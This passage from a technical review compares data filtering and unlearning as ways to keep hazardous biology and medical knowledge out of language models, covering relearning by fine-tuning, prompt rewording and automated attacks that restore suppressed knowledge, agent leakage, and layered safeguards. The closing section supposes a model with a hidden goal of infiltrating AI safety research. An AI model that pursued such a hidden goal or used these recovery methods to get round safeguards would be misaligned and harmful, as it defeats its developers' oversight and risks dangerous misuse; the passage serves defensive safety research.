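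However, the suppression does not have to begin early. When it started 60% of the way through pretraining, with the same number of ascent steps, the 521-million-parameter model was slightly more resistant, at 16 times the filtering baseline, but its biology performance also declined more. The successful runs all combined suppression with a long stretch of ordinary training. A developer with a finished model might get some of the benefit by resuming pretraining with ascent steps mixed in. The experiments don't test this, and it would take a lot of compute, since even the late start left 40% of pretraining to run.

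### Ignorance or obstruction

DETER's models relearn medicine more slowly than filtered models, which are approximate oracles, so most of the extra resistance has to be obstruction.

The models' behaviour before the attack supports the same conclusion. Filtering raised the one-billion-parameter model's loss on PubMed text by 0.21, which lowers the typical probability of a correct token by about a fifth. DETER raised the loss by 8.04, which makes a correct token about 3,000 times less likely. As with TAR, ignorance of the subject alone would not raise the loss that much.

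A high starting loss does not explain the resistance by itself, though. RMU raised the loss by about 4, and most of that increase disappeared early in fine-tuning. In *DETER*, the main method's optimiser keeps separate running averages of past gradients for the ordinary steps and the ascent steps. When the researchers used one shared set of averages for the smallest model, its medical loss before the attack rose by 11 instead of 0.5, yet it was no harder to fine-tune.

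DETER may also be removing some medical content that the filter missed. The filter missed about 1% of medical documents, and other documents mention medicine in passing. This could explain part of the effect, but token filtering also deals with such passages, and it only doubled the fine-tuning needed.

The results on medical exam questions are less clear. The researchers continued the attack on the largest DETER model to 16 million tokens, well past the point where it had caught up on PubMed text. It still did worse on the questions than the document-filtered model, but about as well as the token-filtered model, which had been filtered more thoroughly. We would expect this result if the DETER model simply knew less.

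For someone releasing a model, the distinction between obstruction and ignorance may not matter much, because a delay is useful whatever causes it. But obstruction is harder to rely on, because an attacker might find an untried way around it, whereas if the model really lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it. The paper reports no test of whether DETER's models learn unrelated subjects at normal speed, which would show how specific the obstruction is.

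### Why 0.1 million tokens undo one filter and 300 million do not undo another

In *DETER*, an attacker needed only 0.10 million tokens to undo document filtering, while filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted attack after 305 million. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in how the researchers defined recovery.

| Study | What the filter removed | Measure of recovery | Tokens needed |
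|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER*, 1 billion parameters | Medical documents | Loss on PubMed text | 0.10 million |
| *Beyond Data Filtering*, 254 million | Wikipedia's biology articles | Loss on other Wikipedia biology articles | 85 million |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion | Dual-use biology | Correct answers to WMDP questions | Still resistant at 305 million |

The attacker in *DETER* used about 41,000 tokens per step, so 0.10 million tokens is two or three steps, which is too few for the model to learn medicine. The model had to close a gap of only 0.21 to match the unfiltered model, which had never been fine-tuned on PubMed. It could have done that by learning the headings, citations and stock phrases of PubMed articles, without learning much about disease.

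The researchers' own measurements support this. Before the attack, the 521-million-parameter filtered model's average loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's. By the time it caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed text, the difference was 1.54, so it had not improved on the questions.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the attacker's text and the test text both came from Wikipedia, whose style the model had already learned well, so it could gain little from learning style. The full corpus contained roughly 140 million tokens of biology, so the attacker needed more than half as much biology text as the filter had removed.

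The attacks also differed in strength. *DETER* used the fastest of several learning rates to attack each model, while *Deep Ignorance* reports a single rate for its fine-tuning runs. A better-tuned attack in *Deep Ignorance* might have been more effective with 305 million tokens. Determining how much of the gap is real would require applying both measures to the same models.

Maiwald and colleagues report results less favourable to filtering. They pretrained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and removed the viral proteins from the training data. Filtering made the models clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities nearly intact. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had three billion parameters. The cost rose with model size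 because larger models had more lost performance to recover.

The attacker had ideal data in this case because viral protein sequences are mostly public. The argument that a lack of data will limit attackers holds only in fields where the dangerous text is scattered or secret.

### The costs and limits of filtering

The developer has to decide what is dangerous before pretraining begins. If someone discovers a new hazard a month after release, filtering can't address it without another pretraining run. Developers also have trouble knowing which text to remove. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, research has not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Cloud and colleagues worry that a model could learn enough from general biology to help with a weapon, in which case a narrow filter would fail and a broad one would ruin the model for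 biologists.

Maiwald and colleagues found that removing only certain families of viruses made the models worse mainly at those families, so related proteins had not made up for the missing ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that the developer has to name every family that matters.

Filtering also requires a label for every document. A classifier can assign these with little computation, but experts have to supply or check its training examples. UNDO, by contrast, needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. A filter that misses very little also removes a lot of harmless text. The one in *DETER* caught 99% of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. A more balanced setting would have left 15% of the medical documents in.

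Filtering worsens performance on neighbouring subjects. In *DETER*, it barely affected the largest model's performance on general questions, but the model's average loss on correct answers in biology rose by 0.44, which lowers the typical probability of each correct token by about a third.

The *Deep Ignorance* test with research abstracts showed that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers note that a model adds little if the answer is easy to look up, since a person could use the same search tool. This argument is weaker when the model can combine and apply what it finds better than the person could.

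Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Other groups that removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise facts may come from a small share of documents, whereas tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests may not depend on any particular text. RepSelect's results were also weaker for tendencies than for knowledge.

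Language model developers have disclosed little about how they filter. Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most frontier labs use basic filtering as part of their safety work. But *Deep Ignorance* reviewed public statements up to 2025 and found no precise account of what the developers had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and that ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

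### When each option makes sense

Filtering is the better choice for a developer who plans to release the weights, has not yet pretrained the model, and can say in advance which facts are dangerous. It suits a specialised subject that makes up a small part of the corpus and on which an attacker would struggle to find good text. Token filtering is worth the extra labelling when dangerous passages appear in otherwise useful documents.

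Gradient masking is better when labels are unreliable, or when the developer wants one version of the model with the knowledge and another without it. A developer who mainly wants to delay an attacker can add suppression during pretraining to a filter with few extra resources, although the evidence for this covers only models with up to one billion parameters.

Post-hoc unlearning is for hazards discovered too late to filter out of the pretraining data. If the weights will be public, the developer should distil the unlearned model into new or heavily damaged weights where the budget allows. Otherwise, it is safest to assume that someone will restore the knowledge within days of release. If a single web search can turn up the dangerous information, neither filtering nor unlearning will give much protection.

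## When suppression is enough: models whose weights stay private

Most attacks on unlearning begin by fine-tuning the model. People who use a closed-weight model can't do that unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Otherwise they can only send text and read the reply, so knowledge left in the weights does no harm unless a prompt can draw it out.

For this reason, Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough in many commercial deployments, as long as the model does not reproduce the knowledge under the conditions the developer expects. Lee doubts that any method can remove knowledge with little compute, but in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* still calls compute-efficient unlearning viable wherever suppression is sufficient. The two sides therefore largely agree about weaker threats. It is harder to decide which threats are weak enough, and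 that depends on what kind of access people have to the model.

Suppression can also deal with hazards discovered too late to filter out of the training data. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this, K-FADE, which aims to suppress the forget set while disturbing everything else as little as possible. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on retain text is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta$, where the matrix $G$ records how sensitive those predictions are to each weight and each pair of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the forget loss, the change that raises this loss most for a given KL divergence is proportional to $G^{-1}g$.

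Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the forget loss is (1, 1), and the retain predictions are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. An ordinary gradient step of (0.01, 0.01) raises the forget loss by about 0.02 and disturbs the retain predictions by ½(100 × 0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.005. A step of (0.001, 0.1) disturbs them by the same amount but raises the forget loss by about 0.10, five times as much.

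Eight such steps on a single GPU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions to about the same level as RMU, while MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. K-FADE changed the model's predictions on 30,000 everyday instructions about 40% less than RMU did. But both methods made the model write gibberish on some prompts that mentioned viruses or hacking, which would be a problem for paying users such as biology students. Ren and colleagues consider damage to general ability the most critical obstacle to deployment, and in mid-2025 they found no commercial product that offered unlearning or claimed to use it.

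### What prompts can bring back

Suppression is best at stopping direct answers, so hidden knowledge hardly matters when people simply ask a question. It is less reliable against determined users. In 2024, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* tested eight unlearned models by rewording questions, translating them and adding solved examples from other subjects. Four of the models had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity and received a score for each, making 12 results. The best of these prompts raised the score on the forgotten subject in 11 of the 12, though never to the original model's level.

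Some of those increases are less alarming than they look. An RMU version of Zephyr-7B rose from 15% to 29% on WMDP biology, where guessing would score 25%. It started below chance because it often gave no answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 39% to 32%, so the prompt mainly got the model to answer more often. However, a Llama 3 8B model unlearned with LLMU, a variant of gradient ascent, rose from 3% to 37%, which is more than guessing can explain.

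Automated attacks can do more. One cited by Ren and colleagues searched for text to add to each question and recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge without access to the weights. Rewording still worked in 2025 tests by Shah and colleagues. Some newer methods seem more resistant, since worked examples restored an NPO model's biology score almost completely but did not improve the RepSelect model's score.

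A provider can also defend against prompting in ways that the developer of an open-weight model cannot. It can log queries, limit how many a customer sends, and change the model once it notices a bypass. These defences don't help once the attacker has the answer, so suppression is better suited to information that does harm through repeated use than to a secret that does harm if it leaks even once.

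### Agents that can look things up

In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning in agents, which are models that work in several steps and can call tools such as a search engine or a database. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and tried to make agents forget 1,000 of them. In each test, the facts to forget were in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable collection of text, or a database. The researchers counted a leak if the requested fact appeared anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results or final answer, or in a summary they asked for afterwards.

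The table gives the leak rates for Llama 3.1 8B before any unlearning.

| Where the fact was | Leaked in the final answer (%) | Leaked anywhere (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15 | 68 |
| Prompt | 19 | 22 |
| Searchable text | 20 | 60 |
| Database | 83 | 86 |

In the last three rows, the weights never contained the facts, so tests that examine only the weights, including TOFU's, found nothing to forget. The agent still leaked the facts on 22 to 86% of queries, and better unlearning would not change this. What the weights contain matters less as an agent can look up more. A company asked to erase someone's address must also delete it from its database. Similarly, an agent with a search engine can find public hazardous information, and a model that lacks this information can still use it once it is in the prompt.

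The higher leak rates assume that the user can see everything the agent writes and reads. A service that displays only final answers would leak less, but a user could still ask for a summary, which accounts for nearly all of the extra leakage from the weights. Filtering the visible text did not stop the leaks. One filter cut database leaks in the final answer from 83% to 46%, but the correct value appeared in the tool results as often as before.

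Yu and colleagues also tested 20 published unlearning methods on facts stored in the weights, and found that none demonstrably removed them. Many of the methods stopped leaks by breaking the agent. With Mistral 7B, 11 of the 20 made the agent fail at least half of its tasks, although the original agent almost never failed. The next table therefore includes only methods that kept at least 80% of the answers the model should retain and raised the failure rate by no more than 20 percentage points. Its leak score gives partial credit for partly correct answers, such as the right city, so even an oracle scores above zero.

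| Model | Before unlearning (%) | Best usable method (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 65 (ELM) | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 51 | 25 (RMU) | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77 | 25 (LoKU) | 7 |

ELM trains a model to give fluent but uninformed answers, and LoKU lowers the probability of the unwanted word while raising that of the next most likely word. No method performed best on more than one model, so a developer would have to test several on its own system. The best results were useful reductions in leakage, but even without further changes to their weights, these models still leaked at least three times as much as an oracle.

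Changing the form of the question revealed even more. NPO lowered Llama's recall of the facts from 78% to 52%, but Llama still gave the right answer the highest probability among four options 95% of the time, compared with 11% for the oracle. This test would be harder to run on a service that hides these probabilities.

Simple rewording had no such effect. On Mistral, the only model where the agent was equally reliable with both wordings, leakage fell by up to two percentage points. This is limited reassurance, because the researchers tried only one fixed alternative wording and a determined attacker would keep trying others. The tests also used facts added by fine-tuning, which seem easier to suppress than facts from pretraining.

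The most successful method, ECO, leaves the weights unchanged, so all the facts are still in them. It recognises questions about a person the model is meant to forget and replaces the name with noise before the model processes it. On Mistral, ECO scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that combines forgetting, retained knowledge and reliability, compared with 0.87 for the oracle. This is good evidence that a closed-weight model does not need to have knowledge removed if something reliably recognises the questions it should not answer.

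Here, however, the researchers told ECO which questions were about forgotten people. A real service would need a classifier to identify them, and the results would depend on its accuracy. When a detector flags a question, another method, O3, switches off the part of the model that holds the facts. O3 leaked nothing with a perfect detector, but it leaked on 35% of queries when the detector was right only half the time.

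### Fine-tuning services

Some providers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it by uploading data. This gives customers indirect access to any knowledge that unlearning didn't remove. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models that had been through K-FADE, RMU or ELM for 200 steps, with eight examples per step, and the models regained nearly all of their biology accuracy. For RMU and ELM, even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was enough, so a customer could undo the unlearning by accident.

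The provider does have one advantage, which is that it can change the weights again before anyone uses the model. McKinney and colleagues suggest storing the weight change from the original unlearning and adding it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{served}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The earlier network with output $w_2w_1x$ shows how this can work. Unlearning moved its weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0), a change of (0, −1). Three steps of relearning bring the weights to about (1.18, 0.84), which returns the output for $x=1$ to 0.99. Adding the stored change gives (1.18, −0.16) and an output of −0.19. This single addition suppresses the capability again, although it leaves $w_1$ larger than it was after pretraining.

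In the experiments, adding the stored change lowered biology accuracy again, even when the attacker had trained directly on the forget set. K-FADE's change worked better than RMU's or ELM's, but it restored only some of the original effect. The comparison measures accuracy on the forgotten subject, so it doesn't show how much of the customer's own fine-tuning survives. The simulated attackers also didn't try to find weights that would resist the correction. A provider could reduce the risk further by screening uploaded data, but the Wikipedia result means screening for dangerous text would not be enough.

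### Stolen or released weights

If someone steals a closed model's weights, they can fine-tune it like an open-weight model, so the findings on relearning apply. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few related samples fully restored knowledge that had been unlearned by misdirecting the models' internal activations. Unrelated samples did not restore it, although Wikipedia text did restore knowledge in McKinney and colleagues' tests. But a thief who wants a model's virology knowledge would presumably have some text about virology.

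Suppression therefore gives almost no protection once the weights leak, so its value depends on how likely a leak is. It also gives almost none when a developer releases the weights of a model it has replaced. A company that expects to do this should choose its safeguards as if the model were open-weight from the start.

### What an extra layer adds

A closed-weight model usually has other safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and classifiers that check inputs and outputs. Unlearning is useful alongside them even if it stops only some of the attacks that get past them.

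Let $R$, $C$ and $U$ be the events that an attack gets past refusal training, the classifiers and unlearning. The chance that the attack succeeds is

$$P(R)\,P(C\mid R)\,P(U\mid R,C).$$

The protection unlearning adds depends on the last factor, which is its failure rate against attacks that have already beaten two other safeguards. This rate can be much higher than unlearning's average failure rate, because such attacks are not typical.

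The next table uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. We assume that the three safeguards fail independently within each group of users.

| | Casual users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 900 | 100 |
| Refusal training fails | 5% | 50% |
| Classifiers fail | 2% | 40% |
| Unlearning fails | 30% | 95% |
| Expected successes without unlearning | 0.9 | 20 |
| Expected successes with unlearning | 0.27 | 19 |

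We would expect 20.9 successful attacks a year without unlearning and 19.3 with it, a reduction of 8%. Using only average failure rates would make the reduction look like 63%. Across all 1,000 attempts, the three safeguards fail 9.5%, 5.8% and 36.5% of the time, and multiplying these rates as if failures were independent gives 5.5 successes without unlearning and 2.0 with it.

If experts always got past the unlearning, the reduction would be only 3%. Unlearning could even increase the risk if it made the developer less careful elsewhere. Suppose the developer relaxed the classifiers because of the unlearning, and experts got past them 45% of the time instead of 40%. The expected number of successes would be 21.6, more than with no unlearning.

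Unlearning, refusal training and classifiers may fail on the same prompts. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* concludes that the tested methods teach the model a filter for harmful questions, and Ren and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent makes a model treat the forgotten subject as a signal to act ignorant. Refusal training and classifiers also depend on recognising the subject, so a prompt that disguises it might get past all three. This is probably less true of unlearning methods such as RepSelect, which held up against worked examples in the prompt.

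A developer can estimate $P(U\mid R,C)$ directly by collecting prompts that have already got past the refusal training and classifiers, trying them on the unlearned model, and measuring the share that still produces the dangerous answer. If unlearning stops even a quarter of these prompts without making the model much worse for ordinary users, it is probably worth having.

### When the risk comes from the model itself

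A developer may also worry about what the model itself would do with its knowledge. Lee's post links this worry to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. In one kind, called an inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not cause some harm even if it tried.

Lee gives the example of a model with a hidden goal of infiltrating AI safety research. If it really lacks details about where researchers hold their discussions or what their test environments look like, it can do less damage. It might still work some of this out, but Lee expects it would be easier to catch doing so, provided it reasons in text people can read.

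Suppression cannot support this argument, because it shows only that the model did not use the knowledge under the conditions tested. Keeping the weights private doesn't help either, since the model itself runs on them. A model working on a long task also writes much of its own context, and might accidentally or deliberately produce text that brings the knowledge back. Lee argues this from reasoning and does not test a model that tries to recover its own suppressed knowledge.

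The developer's own later training is a more concrete problem. If 200 steps of training on Wikipedia text can restore the biology knowledge that RMU suppressed, a routine update might do the same by accident. The developer can test for this after each update and apply the unlearning again, but an inability argument that depends on doing this repeatedly is weak.

For this kind of safety case, a developer needs to keep the information out of the training data, or distil a teacher that does not reveal it into new weights. The safety case must also include a record of how the developer trained the model, because nobody can prove that a finished set of weights lacks the information. A closed-weight developer that has only suppressed the knowledge can still deploy the model, but its safety case has to rest on monitoring and controlling what the model does.
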